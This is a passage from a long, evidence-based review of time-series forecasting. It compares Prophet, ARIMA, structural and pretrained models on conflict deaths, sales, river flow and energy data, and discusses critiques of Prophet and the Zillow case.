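Forecasts that repeated the last observed month did well in 2019 and very badly in 2023. Their average score of 679 in 2023, across about 190 countries, means they missed by roughly 130,000 deaths a month in total. Most of that error probably comes from Ethiopia, which recorded an enormous death toll in October 2022, the last month of data, before a ceasefire in November. The 12-month benchmark gave October a weight of only one in twelve.

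In 2022, even the random draws predicted deaths slightly better than forecasts based on a country's own recent history. The largest errors that year came from Ukraine and Ethiopia, where there had been little sign of deaths on that scale in the previous 12 months.

The 12-month benchmark was hard for submitted models to beat. In PRIO's February 2025 count, versions of it led the rankings for both countries and small squares. Randahl and Vegelius's model, described in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), was close behind in the country rankings. The 2024 preprint of *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* explains that this model defines several states of conflict, estimates how often countries move between them, and draws the number of deaths according to the state a country has reached. It can therefore represent a lasting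 move from peace to war, unlike a trend made of connected lines.

For the small squares, *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) uses a large set of predictors, including past violence, population and climate. Its main model had a lower CRPS than every benchmark in all six test years. It beat the best benchmark by 4% to 10% in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2023, but by less than 0.5% in 2021 and 2022, when a few enormous surges accounted for most of the error. The paper's models also ranked first among submissions for the small squares in the 2024–25 test.

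Mittermaier and colleagues found that their forecasts were better at identifying which places would be dangerous than which months. This is unsurprising for a method that relies heavily on past violence, since fighting tends to return to the same areas, but the timing of fighting depends on decisions that aren't in the data.

Full-year forecasts can also change quickly. PRIO (2025) reported in its outlook for 2026 that projected deaths in Sudan had more than doubled within a month as the situation there deteriorated.

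### Prophet's results on conflict deaths

None of the 24 models in the VIEWS challenge was Prophet or a structural model like the one for the seat-belt law. The only direct test of Prophet on counts of conflict deaths seems to be in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which develops a neural network for these counts and compares it with five other methods. Its data cover a wider range of violence than the challenge's, including fighting between groups with no state involved.

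The test months run from August 2024 to July 2025, with forecasts made one to twelve months ahead. The table shows each method's root mean squared error averaged over the twelve horizons. It omits two methods whose errors were extremely large or infinite.

| Method | Countries | Small squares |
|---|---|---|
| DynAttn | 191 | 12.5 |
| VIEWS's own forecasts | 407 | 17.1 |
| LSTM, an older type of neural network | 432 | 15.5 |
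| Prophet | 521 | 17.8 |

Prophet did worst of these four in both columns. Its country-level error was 239 deaths one month ahead and 994 two months ahead, which is erratic for a method that extends a curve. It had a lower error than VIEWS at three of the twelve horizons. Iacus and colleagues describe exaggerated peaks and erratic fluctuations in Prophet's forecasts for small areas, though VIEWS had the same problem.

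These figures are weak evidence about Prophet's typical error, because a few countries dominate them. Ukraine had 57,166 deaths over the test period, or about 4,800 a month. If the forecast for Ukraine were off by 3,000 deaths in one month and the forecasts for the other 190 countries were perfect, the root mean squared error would be 3,000/√191 = 217. One competing method had infinite errors, which suggests that the researchers did not tune the other methods carefully. The comparison also leaves out the 12-month benchmark that led the VIEWS rankings, so it doesn't show whether Prophet improves on forecasts based on a country's recent history.

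No published study seems to have tested a structural model on monthly conflict deaths, or either Prophet or a structural model on the volume of news coverage. The case against using them on such series rests mainly on the form of the models, especially their noise distribution.

### The chance of crossing a threshold

An aid agency deciding where to send supplies may care less about the expected number of deaths than about the chance of a major war. Hegre and colleagues point out that the mean reveals little. For example, a 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths both give a mean of 1.2, but only the second includes a risk of large-scale violence.

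Prophet and the standard structural model both use normally distributed noise, which makes their intervals symmetric around the central forecast. Suppose a country's deaths in a future month have the following distribution:

- a 90% chance of no deaths
- an 8% chance of 50 deaths
- a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths

The mean is 24 deaths and the standard deviation is 140. A normal distribution with these values gives a 95% interval from −251 to 299 deaths. This interval contains the outcome 98% of the time, so a coverage test would reveal little error, but the table shows that the distribution's probabilities for particular thresholds are badly wrong. The last column uses a normal distribution fitted to the logarithm of deaths plus one.

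| Threshold | True probability | Normal distribution | Normal distribution on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 25 deaths | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| At least 200 deaths | 2% | 10% | 0.03% |
| At least 500 deaths | 2% | 0.03% | 0.002% |

The symmetric distribution makes a month with at least 25 deaths five times as likely as it really is, and a month with at least 500 about one-sixtieth as likely. It also assigns a 43% probability to a negative number of deaths. Setting the negative values to zero would give a month without deaths a 43% chance, when the true chance is 90%.

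Taking logarithms helps with bursts in traffic to a busy web page, but in the conflict-death series it makes the risk of a major war look even smaller. Nine months in ten are still exactly zero on the log scale, and a normal distribution can't fit both that spike at zero and a long tail on one side.

Iacus and colleagues say Prophet does not provide threshold probabilities. A user can estimate them from the share of its simulated paths that exceed the threshold, but those paths include the same symmetric noise. Wider intervals would raise the probability of 500 deaths, but they would also raise the probability of 25, which is already too high.

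Mittermaier and colleagues avoid this problem with a hurdle model, which has two parts. The first estimates the probability of at least one death, and the second estimates how many people die if there are any. In the example, the first part should give 10%. The model then sets 900 of its 1,000 draws to zero and takes the other 100 from the second part. If 20 of those are above 500, the forecast probability of more than 500 deaths is 2%, which is correct.

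DynAttn uses a related method, the zero-inflated negative binomial distribution, which combines an extra probability of zero with a skewed distribution for counts. Iacus and colleagues use it to map the chance of at least 25 deaths in each country and at least one death in each small grid square.

Both methods can represent a small chance of a disaster, but they must estimate it from the available data. For one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of Mittermaier and colleagues' draws for 2018 were zeros, but a significant number of people died there that year.

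## Accuracy tests on many series

Conflict deaths differ greatly from the data that Taylor and Letham designed Prophet for. Prophet works best on series with strong seasonal effects and several seasons of history, according to its entry in the R package archive, CRAN's *Automatic Forecasting Procedure* (2026). Researchers have tested it on thousands of sales, economic and river-flow series, and it has usually been less accurate than older methods such as exponential smoothing and ARIMA, though how much less depends heavily on the data and the forecast horizon.

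### Monthly, quarterly and yearly series

Nikolaos Kourentzes, a forecasting researcher, tested Prophet on the M3 data, 3,003 mostly short business and economic series from a forecasting competition whose results appeared in 2000. Peter Cotton, an applied mathematician, quotes the outcome in an article on Data Science Central. Prophet's mean absolute scaled error (MASE) was at best almost 16% and at worst almost 44% higher than that of exponential smoothing.

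Prophet is poorly suited to the M3 data because its developers intended it for hourly, daily and weekly data, and nearly all the M3 series are monthly, quarterly or yearly. Such series have no weekly pattern, and individual holidays barely show in them, so Prophet can use only its trend and yearly seasonal curve.

That excuse is fair but incomplete, because Prophet's slow response to a recent shift in level comes from its design and would put it at a disadvantage on daily data too.

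Nixtla's *AutoARIMAProphet adapter* reports a gap of similar size on more than 100,000 series. Nixtla's automatic ARIMA had a MAPE 17% lower than Prophet's and used 1/37 of the computing time. Nixtla makes rival forecasting software, so it has an interest in the result. It tuned Prophet's settings on past data, so untuned defaults can't explain the difference. But most of the series come from M4, a later competition in which about 95% of the data are again monthly, quarterly or yearly.

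Nixtla concludes that Prophet is not a model for forecasting "at scale", a critical reference to the title of Taylor and Letham's paper. Facebook used "scale" differently in its 2017 launch post. It played down computing time and meant the variety of forecasting problems and the difficulty of getting people to trust so many forecasts.

A data scientist's blog page called *Forecasting* (not the 2020 review with the same title) describes a vendor-independent test on monthly sales from roughly 3,000 shops in shopping malls. Prophet did worse on average than ARIMA and two kinds of exponential smoothing. It was the best of the four for about 13–14% of the shops, compared with the 25% expected if all four were equally good. Tuning and fitting Prophet took almost two days, while the others took 20 to 30 minutes.

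### Daily sales at 6,032 online shops

Online sales are much closer to what Prophet's developers had in mind. In *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting*, Jung, Kwak and colleagues (2020) used daily sales from January 2016 to September 2020 for 6,032 shops on the website of Naver, a South Korean internet company. They kept only shops that had sold something every day since the start of 2019, to make the series as predictable as possible.

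The comparison used seven-day forecasts for ten separate test weeks and included 72 combinations of settings for Prophet, which is far more tuning than most users do. The table gives each method's best average score.

| Method | Root mean squared error | MAPE | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network | 72.2 | 26.7% | – |
| Linear regression on recent sales | 73.2 | 30.0% | – |
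| DeepAR, a recurrent neural network | 76.7 | 28.4% | 0.132 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 79.1 | 31.8% | 0.165 |
| DeepState, a structural model run by a neural network | 79.1 | 31.4% | 0.152 |
| Average of the last few days | 79.3 | 34.8% | – |
| Prophet | 82.2 | 41.5% | 0.194 |

The last column scores the ends of an 80% prediction interval. Sales should exceed the upper end only 10% of the time, so each unit by which sales exceed it adds 0.9 to the loss, and each unit by which they fall short adds 0.1. With an upper end of 120, sales of 140 give a loss of 18 and sales of 100 give a loss of 2. The two weights are swapped for the lower end. The researchers then divide the losses by total sales.

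Prophet came last on all three measures, behind even a plain average of recent days. Its squared error was only 4% higher than the plain average's, but its percentage error was 19% higher. Prophet's disadvantage was probably greater at small shops, because large shops dominate the squared error while every shop counts equally in the percentage error.

Jung and colleagues attribute Prophet's poor performance to its design. Sales patterns kept changing, and Prophet could follow them only by bending its trend. The seasonal patterns were not smooth and varied from one cycle to the next, so fixed waves fitted them poorly. Loosening the prior on the trend helped, but loosening the prior on seasonality did not, as expected, since that prior hardly constrains the model at its default value.

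Two of their choices put Prophet at a disadvantage. They listed no holidays, because they could not identify all the events that affected so many shops. They also apparently left the changepoints in the first 80% of the history, although they tuned the two priors and the choice between additive and multiplicative seasonality. For the latest test week, the last possible changepoint would fall in early October 2019, so the trend's slope could not change during the first nine months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when online shopping changed a great deal. A later changepoint might have narrowed the gap, but it would have made the forecasts more sensitive to short bursts.

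### One step ahead and a year ahead

Short horizons are difficult for Prophet because its forecasts do not start from the latest observation. In *Comparing Prophet and Deep Learning to ARIMA in Forecasting Wholesale Food Prices*, Menculini, Marini and colleagues (2021) forecast the price of rice, Gorgonzola and cured ham one week ahead at an Italian wholesaler. They excluded all data after the first national lockdown, so the pandemic did not affect the results. Prophet was quick to set up but "considerably less accurate" than ARIMA and neural networks.

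Their statistical tests could not rule out that the logarithms of the prices behave much like a random walk, for which last week's price is the best forecast. Suppose a price typically moves 1 cent a week in a random direction, and Prophet's curve usually ends 3 cents away from the latest price. One week ahead, the naive forecast has a typical error of 1 cent, and Prophet's is √(1² + 3²) = 3.2 cents, about three times as large. Fifty weeks ahead, the naive forecast's typical error is √50 = 7.1 cents. If Prophet extends a flat trend, its error is √(50 + 9) = 7.7 cents, which is 9% larger.

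Ignoring recent data can even improve forecasts at long horizons. In *Large-scale assessment of Prophet for multi-step ahead forecasting of monthly streamflow*, Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2018) forecast river flow in 513 American catchments (the area of land that drains into a river). They fitted eight methods to data from 1980 to 2012, forecast all twelve months of 2013, and ranked the methods for each river from 1 (best) to 8 by root mean squared error.

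| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Prophet | 3.87 |
| Prophet with temperature | 3.94 |
| Average flow for the same month in past years | 3.95 |
| ARFIMA, an ARIMA model with a long memory | 4.18 |
| Prophet with rainfall | 4.34 |
| Prophet with both | 4.89 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 5.58 |

The eighth method repeated the previous year's values. Since the eight ranks must add up to 36, its average was about 5.25.

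Prophet had the best average rank, but a table of monthly averages ranked almost as well. The two forecasts were probably very similar, because Tyralis and Papacharalampous removed the seasonal pattern before fitting Prophet and put it back afterwards, so Prophet supplied little more than a long-run trend. Exponential smoothing came last, most likely because it carried the latest level through the whole next year. A river that runs high in December tends to drift back towards its average, and Prophet's stiff trend makes its forecasts do much the same by default.

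The paper's summary calls forecasting with and without weather data "equally useful", rather than Prophet and its rivals. The weather data could hardly have helped, because the researchers had to forecast the rainfall and temperature of 2013 too, which they did by applying Prophet to past weather. Differences between the methods were also mostly small, but all the forecasts cover one year and neighbouring rivers share the same weather, so the 513 results amount to far fewer independent tests.

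Measuring error on a yearly total can also favour a method that misses individual months. In an undated company test described by The Data Lab, Prophet came closest to the total of a year's sales, missing by less than 300,000 out of more than 100 million, while the old manual forecast missed by over 15 million. DeepAR had smaller errors by the usual measures. A forecast that is 10 too high in January and 10 too low in February has a total error of zero, so a method can do well on totals if it gets the overall level right. The total may be all that matters for an annual budget, but planning a warehouse's monthly stock requires the other measures.

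### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use far fewer series, so each result depends more on the particular data. *Data-driven jet fuel demand forecasting* (Contini, Cacciarelli and Kulahci, 2025) forecasts three daily series of fuel sales at Copenhagen Airport 30 days ahead, three times in a row, with every method tuned on earlier data. The fuel figures in the first two columns are scaled, and lower is better in every column.

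| Series | Seasonal ARIMA, root mean squared error | Prophet, root mean squared error | Seasonal ARIMA, SMAPE | Prophet, SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large national airline | 0.971 | 0.992 | 17.0% | 23.2% |
| A low-cost airline | 0.253 | 0.462 | 10.4% | 21.5% |
| All the supplier's customers | 0.580 | 0.624 | 6.7% | 7.8% |

The national airline's demand was stable, and its data end in March 2020. Prophet's squared error for this airline was only 2% higher than ARIMA's. The low-cost airline stopped flying for part of the pandemic, and its demand rose sharply during the test period. ARIMA missed the start of that rise but soon adapted. Prophet can't adapt this way, and its error was 83% higher. The pandemic doesn't fully explain this gap, though, since the airport total covers the same years and Prophet's error there was 8% higher.

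Flight schedules are one of the few regressors whose future values a forecaster largely knows. Adding the schedules and overall flight numbers reduced Prophet's error for the low-cost airline from 0.462 to 0.411, still well above ARIMA's error without them. For the whole airport, adding similar data improved both methods' forecasts, ARIMA's more than Prophet's.

Even so, Prophet would have been a large improvement for the fuel supplier. The company's own experience-based forecasts for the airport had a SMAPE of 17.5%, more than twice Prophet's. Contini and colleagues had no comparable figure for the two airlines.

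Baron and Karpinski (2025), in *The Relevance of AWS Chronos*, tested forecasting methods on daily bicycle rentals in Washington DC, split into subscribers and casual customers. To imitate an analyst's first trial, they gave every method a history only two to five times as long as the forecast and did very little tuning. Prophet did worse than ARIMA and a pretrained model at horizons of a week, a month and a quarter. For the one-week forecasts, repeating the previous week matched or nearly matched the best method.

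Much of this result probably comes from the set-up. The longest history was 455 days, too short for Prophet's default yearly pattern, so Prophet had to treat seasonal changes as part of the trend. When Baron and Karpinski forecast subscribers' July rentals from 124 days of history instead of 62, Prophet's quantile loss rose by 96%. The extra two months reach back to the end of winter, so the fitted trend would include the whole spring increase and extend it into July, when rentals level off. ARIMA's loss rose by 71%, which suggests it had a similar problem.

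In *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework*, Shapiro and Panvelwala (2026) are more favourable to Prophet. They compare it with several ARIMA models and a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. They call Prophet's accuracy competitive and argue that its standard settings make results easier to reproduce. However, they use only two datasets, which is weak evidence about accuracy in general. One is Tesla's share price, which they chose as a hard case where they did not expect Prophet to do best.

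### Peter Cotton's critique

Cotton's article is the best-known attack on Prophet. Cotton wrote it after trying to include the package in a collection of forecasting tools and test it on live data, such as hospital waiting times, traffic speeds and bond prices. After one series ran 69, 55, 55, 53, 53, 41, 41, 28, 28, 35, Prophet predicted a next value of 181.

Cotton proposes a crude correction for such cases. It computes the standard deviation of the last five observations and sets an upper limit a few standard deviations above the highest of them, plus a small constant. It sets a lower limit in the same way. If Prophet's forecast falls outside these limits, the correction replaces it with the average of the last three observations. Here the last five values have a standard deviation of about 6, so with three standard deviations the upper limit is roughly 41 + 18 = 59. The forecast of 181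 is far above that, so the correction replaces it with the average of 28, 28 and 35, which is about 30.

Cotton tested this rule on randomly chosen series, using 500 past observations to forecast 50 steps ahead. Where the rule changed the forecast, it reduced the root mean squared error by 25%. A rule this simple could hardly help that much if Prophet already made good use of the latest data. According to the article, most models would respond to a long run of errors in the same direction, while Prophet's forecast continues along the fitted curve.

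Cotton also found that exponential moving averages with fixed, untuned weights beat Prophet at every horizon from 1 to 34 steps. The tests put Prophet at a disadvantage, because many of the series had a new value every few minutes and each model received 400 past values. At one value every fifteen minutes, 400 values cover about four days, which is too short for Prophet to include a weekly pattern by default. Cotton acknowledges that Prophet is not meant for one-step forecasts, and reports that on the hospital data it began to outperform a forecast that repeats the last value at longer horizons.

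Three of the article's factual claims are wrong or misleading. One is Cotton's statement that "the last 20% of data points are not used to estimate the trend component". Prophet does use those points to fit the trend, which is why a late burst of page views could distort it. By default, though, it places no changepoints there, as Menculini and colleagues also explain. The valid complaint is that recent data can affect the slope of the final trend segment but can't make the slope change partway through it.

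Taylor and Letham's paper, which Cotton calls "blissfully comparison free", does compare Prophet with four automatic methods. But it uses only one series, so his complaint about thin evidence is still fair. Cotton also repeatedly blames forecasts on the sampling of parameters, which Prophet doesn't do by default.

Cotton's article also surveys other people's tests, which may be its most useful part. He noticed that nearly all of Prophet's wins came from studies of one or two series, such as electricity demand in Kuwait or air pollution in one place, usually against a single rival. In studies with many series, it lost. Chance and selective publication could produce this pattern. A method that is best for one series in seven, as Prophet was among the mall shops, will come first in about one in seven single-series studies, and researchers are more likely to publish successes.

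Cotton later ranked forecasting packages by Elo rating, the system used for chess players. According to *Forecasting*, Prophet had about 1,600 points and the leader about 2,100. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of 500 points means the lower-rated method should win about 5% of direct comparisons. The ratings are hard to update because the live platform that supplied the data is "currently defunct", according to microprediction, Cotton's GitHub page.

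### What Hyndman and Taylor concluded

Rob Hyndman, co-author of the OTexts forecasting textbook, writes in its third edition that Prophet "rarely gives better forecast accuracy than alternative approaches" (quoted in *Forecasting*). The tests on many series support this, with exceptions for the rivers and the occasional shop where Prophet does best.

The same blog page reports a tweet in which Sean Taylor largely agreed with Cotton's criticism. This fits the 2017 paper, which presents Prophet as a tool for analysts who will inspect and correct its forecasts. Almost none of the large tests include that step, because adjusting 6,000 models by hand is impractical. They measure the automatic forecasts that most users rely on, not how much a knowledgeable analyst could improve them.

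Valery Manokhin, a data scientist, told Analytics India Magazine (*Facebook Prophet falls out of favour*) that Prophet's developers had removed some performance claims from their website after criticism. The magazine doesn't identify the claims. Like Cotton, Manokhin objects that Prophet has no autoregressive terms, which carry the latest values or errors into the next forecast.

### Structural models in similar tests

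Structural models update their estimates after each observation, so they should avoid Prophet's worst failures. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because no large published comparison seems to include both Prophet and a classical structural model like the one used for the seat-belt law.

DeepState, from the online sales test, comes closest to an ordinary structural model. Its best version had a level, a slope and a weekday pattern. A neural network set how far these components could move, and a Kalman filter updated them from past sales. DeepState's percentage error was 24% lower than Prophet's, and its quantile loss was 22% lower. It was about as accurate as seasonal ARIMA and had somewhat better prediction intervals.

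When Jung and colleagues let DeepState's network learn the whole structure of the model, accuracy dropped and the results varied widely from one setting to the next. They suspect that many different structures fit the past data equally well. They also point out that the network received only calendar information and the shop's identity, so it had no information about promotions.

Exponential smoothing is closely related to structural models, so its results also provide evidence about them. Its lead on the M3 data suggests that they may do well on short business series. By the same argument, a local level model would have done badly on the river series, where simple exponential smoothing came last. An analyst could avoid this by making the level return gradually to a long-run average.

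The main accuracy test of a full structural model is by Yi and colleagues, on American unemployment claims, and its results against TBATS were mixed. One series is not enough to rank structural models against ARIMA or exponential smoothing in general.

### Did Prophet cause Zillow's losses?

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes to renovate and resell, but gave up the business on 2 November 2021. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow lost about $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It had bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032. Some people soon blamed Prophet; Development Corporate wrote that the package "may be the root cause" of Zillow's problems.

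According to *Forecasting*, critics concluded that Zillow had used Prophet to forecast house prices because it had advertised for someone skilled in using the package. The advertisement shows that Zillow wanted people who knew Prophet, but not whether Prophet had any part in setting its offers for houses. Companies forecast many other things, including web traffic and staffing.

Prophet is also the wrong kind of tool for the central task of pricing an offer, which requires estimating what a particular house is worth from its size, condition and location, and then how the local market will move before the resale. Prophet could help only with the market's movement. Statsig's *In Defense of Zillow’s Besieged Data Scientists* rejects the idea that Zillow's staff had simply installed Prophet and used it, but it is a company blog post that offers an opinion rather than inside evidence.

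Forecasting played a part in the failure. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told investors that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" (Fortune, 2021). Sales of homes between $250,000 and $500,000 were 48% higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but by the autumn year-over-year growth had fallen to about 3%. A Prophet trend fitted in the spring would probably have missed this slowdown, but so would most methods that use only past data.

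Zillow also gave other reasons, and Wolf Street (2021) lists six from its announcement, including limited capacity and a shortage of labour and supplies. A renovation backlog meant that Zillow held homes for longer, so it had to forecast prices further ahead and had more money exposed to price changes. On Statsig's figures, it had 7,000 unsold homes that had cost $2.8 billion, so a write-down of $304 million was about 11% of what it had paid. A company that buys three homes for every one it sells can lose that much through an ordinary forecasting error, whatever software it uses.

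## Pretrained models and forecasts that use news

Prophet, ARIMA and structural models all estimate their parameters from the series they forecast. A pretrained forecasting model is a neural network trained once on a large collection of other series, and it forecasts a new series without changing its parameters. Google's TimesFM-3, released on 31 August 2026, has about 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion real and artificial observations.

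Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* that most pretrained forecasting models cut a series' history into short stretches called patches, which helps them pick up local patterns and saves computation.

1. Rescale the history, so that large and small series look alike.
2. Cut it into patches of 32 consecutive values and turn each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers. The 2,905 days of Peyton Manning's page would make 91 patches.
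3. Pass the lists through 20 layers. Each layer updates a patch's list using a weighted mix of the earlier patches, with weights that depend on their contents.
4. Convert the result into nine quantiles for each future period, from 10% to 90%. The outcome should fall below the 90% quantile nine times in ten. The middle quantile, the median, is the central forecast.

In training, the network forecasts stretches whose outcomes are known, and the software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors.

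This procedure doesn't force the seasonal pattern to repeat unchanged or the trend to be continuous, so the model could learn to treat a sudden fall as a jump. But the first day of a jump doesn't show how long it will last, so at best a pretrained model can learn how similar jumps in its training series usually continued.

### TimesFM-3 on 36 kinds of series

Testing these models on public data is difficult because the test data may have been in their training data. In one audit of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models, only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. TimesFM-3's training data include Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, so neither Manning's page nor the Kaggle contest would be a reliable test of it.

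Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, avoided the problem by generating 7,200 artificial series. They used nine processes and four history lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 months), which makes 36 scenarios with 200 series each, and forecast the next 12 months. The processes were:

- three ARIMA processes without seasonality
- a fourth with noise that varies in size over time
- a seasonal ARIMA process whose yearly pattern drifts
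- an exponential smoothing process with a level, a slope and a changing season
- a level with one large break
- S-shaped growth towards a ceiling
- demand that is zero in about 70% of months

The main design has fifteen methods. Eight are classical: a seasonal naive forecast, automatic ARIMA (AutoARIMA), automatic exponential smoothing (AutoETS), two versions of the Theta method, and three combinations of simpler methods. The other seven come from five pretrained models, two of which ran with two settings each.

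In each scenario, we can divide a method's MASE by that of the best method. A ratio of 2 means the method's error was twice that of the best method. The median ratio over the 36 scenarios describes typical accuracy, and the largest ratio describes the worst case.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.02–1.04 | 2.18 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 |
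| TiRex | 1.02–1.04 | 2.24 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.02–1.04 | 2.75 |
| Combination of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| Chronos-Bolt | over 1.04 | 3.06 |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 was never far behind the best method. The other four pretrained models were usually accurate too, but their worst cases were about as bad as AutoARIMA's or worse, so pretraining alone does not make a model robust.

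AutoARIMA did worst on strongly seasonal data with only 24 months of history. Two yearly cycles were too few for it to fit a seasonal model, so it used a non-seasonal one, while the seasonal naive forecast repeated the previous year's values. Without the two-cycle scenarios, AutoARIMA's worst ratio falls to 1.62. With four or more cycles of the drifting seasonal process, its error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's.

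TimesFM-3's advantage also shrinks at long horizons. In a separate run with 48-month forecasts, some series had already levelled off near 200, but TimesFM-3's average forecast for them fell to 128 by the last month. AutoARIMA's error on these series was 70% smaller.

### Breaks, outliers and drifting seasons

Only one of the nine processes contains a break, so only four of the 36 scenarios test one. In those four, the level jumps by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70% of the way through the history. TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate than the classical methods on these scenarios, and its prediction intervals were much better. The classical 80% intervals contained 97% or more of the outcomes, because the break had inflated the estimated variance, as the lockdown did in the café example. TimesFM-3's were about half as wide and contained 83–89%.

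The main design has no outliers. Ebrahim and El-Kotory's team added them in a later version, moving about 3% of past observations by four to six standard deviations. In that version, TimesFM-3's worst ratio was 1.49, compared with 2.09 for the best classical method.

Two of the processes have a seasonal pattern that changes over time, and Theta forecast poorly on the one whose yearly pattern drifts. Theta estimates a single seasonal pattern from the whole history, removes it, forecasts the rest and puts the pattern back. Its MASE on this process rose from 1.94 with 48 months of data to 4.16 with 200.

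A simplified calculation shows why more data made it worse. Suppose January's seasonal effect takes a random step of about 10 each year. Its historical average is then typically 9 away from its latest value after four years, and 22 away after sixteen. The seasonal naive forecast uses only the latest value, so it avoids this error.

Ebrahim and colleagues did not test Prophet, but its fixed yearly pattern should cause the same problem. A structural model with a large enough seasonal variance can follow the drift.

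### Strong and weak trends

Pretrained models may also handle trends more cautiously than classical ones. Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, compared two small Chronos models with four classical methods on 36 real series, using eight forecast origins for each. The study measures trend strength by decomposing the series:

strength = 1 − Var(remainder) / Var(trend + remainder)

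If the remainder has a variance of 20 and the trend and remainder together have a variance of 100, the trend strength is 0.8. Cherif split the series at the median strength, 0.816. Chronos-Bolt won on 78% of the series with weaker trends but 44% of those with stronger trends.

Experiments with artificial trends suggest a reason. Chronos-Bolt's forecast rose at 80% of the true slope when the trend was a straight line, but at only 36% when growth was exponential. Exponential smoothing came within 2% of the true slope in both cases. When growth was levelling off, though, exponential smoothing forecast a slope 34% too steep, while Chronos-Bolt forecast about half the true slope.

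A forecast that flattens slopes should be less wrong when a brief burst tilts the end of a series, but it will also underestimate an epidemic in its early weeks. I would not choose a model by trend strength alone, because Cherif's attempt to switch between methods on this basis did no better than always using Chronos. Some pretrained models may not flatten slopes. On 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, TimesFM-3 extrapolated some recent movements much too far, including the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. Its mean MASE was 0.607, against 0.540 for AutoARIMA, although the difference was not statistically significant.

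### Events announced in advance

Some pretrained models also accept regressors whose future values the forecaster knows, such as a promotion calendar or a weather forecast. In *FETS Benchmark*, Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these inputs on forecasts one to three days ahead across 54 energy datasets. The regressors were calendar features and, where relevant, weather forecasts issued at least nine hours before the forecast origin. The table gives median errors, measured as root mean squared error divided by the typical size of the series.

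| Model and inputs | All data | Wind and solar output | Balancing services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, history only | 0.573 | 0.562 | 2.45 |
| Chronos-2 with regressors | 0.472 | 0.347 | 2.45 |
| TiRex-2, history only | 0.586 | 0.558 | 2.46 |
| TiRex-2 with regressors | 0.474 | 0.334 | 2.43 |
| TimesFM-2.5, history only | 0.587 | 0.566 | 2.42 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with regressors | 0.593 | 0.412 | 3.24 |

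Regressors reduced the overall error of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 by 18–19%, and by about 40% for wind and solar output, which depends directly on the weather. They hardly helped with balancing services, the power grid operators use to correct unexpected gaps between supply and demand. Forecasting those gaps means predicting other people's forecast errors, and a published weather forecast contains little information about its own errors. With regressors, TimesFM-2.5 became more accurate for wind and solar output but less accurate elsewhere.

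The t0 models (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, *t0*, 2026) learn during pretraining how regressors can affect a series. Part of their training data is artificial, with known effects such as closures, level shifts and spikes, and decoy regressors that have no effect. Some network layers combine patches along time, and others combine the target with its regressors at the same point in time.

The network can combine information from known future regressors, such as a promotion calendar, in both directions in time, because the shop already knows next month's promotions. If the calendar's patches could also take in sales figures, they could pass later sales back to earlier dates during training, and the model would learn to rely on the values it is supposed to predict. The t0 models therefore let information flow from the calendar to sales but not from sales to the calendar.

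On 30 public forecasting tasks, adding regressors with known future values raised the skill score of the smaller model, t0-alpha, from 36.7 to 43.0. The score is roughly the percentage by which a model's loss is lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. Adding planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut the loss on daily drugstore sales by 43%. But the regressors made results worse on 11 of the 30 tasks, by up to 15%.

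Timing matters too. Moving the regressors for German electricity prices by 16 hours roughly doubled the loss.

These gains are mostly limited to effects that have occurred before. For a first event, such as the museum's first free day, a written announcement could give the model information that the indicator lacks, if the model can relate free entry to similar events elsewhere.

### Events that have just happened

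We can learn little from the break in the simulation study about the first days after a shock, because even the shortest history includes about seven months of data after the break, enough to show that the change has lasted. News might reveal a lasting change sooner. For example, a report that a border will stay closed for six months points to a lasting change before there is enough data to show it.

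Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*. They used TimesX, a collection of 190 real series of web searches, commodity prices and exchange rates, each with dated descriptions of related events. They compared TimesFM-2.5, which received only the numbers, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a large language model that also received the text.

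On an earlier benchmark with artificial contexts, the language model did far better, but on the real series TimesFM-2.5 did slightly better. The artificial descriptions were so specific that a model could do well by following them almost as instructions, whereas real news seldom gives the size of a change. Simple combinations of the two kinds of model still beat strong baselines on TimesX, so the text contained some useful information. The language model's error also fell by 7% when Liu and Zhou's team replaced the event descriptions in another benchmark with more detailed, checked ones.

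Models newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash have similar difficulty with exact values. In *LEAF*, Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested 16 language models, including recent Claude, Gemini and Grok versions, with and without verified news. For the proprietary models, news improved forecasts of the direction of market prices by 30% and of whether particular events would happen by 25%. In forecasts of exact values, such as electricity demand or temperature, most of the 16 models only matched TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2, which were given no news. For share prices, they failed to beat naive forecasts.

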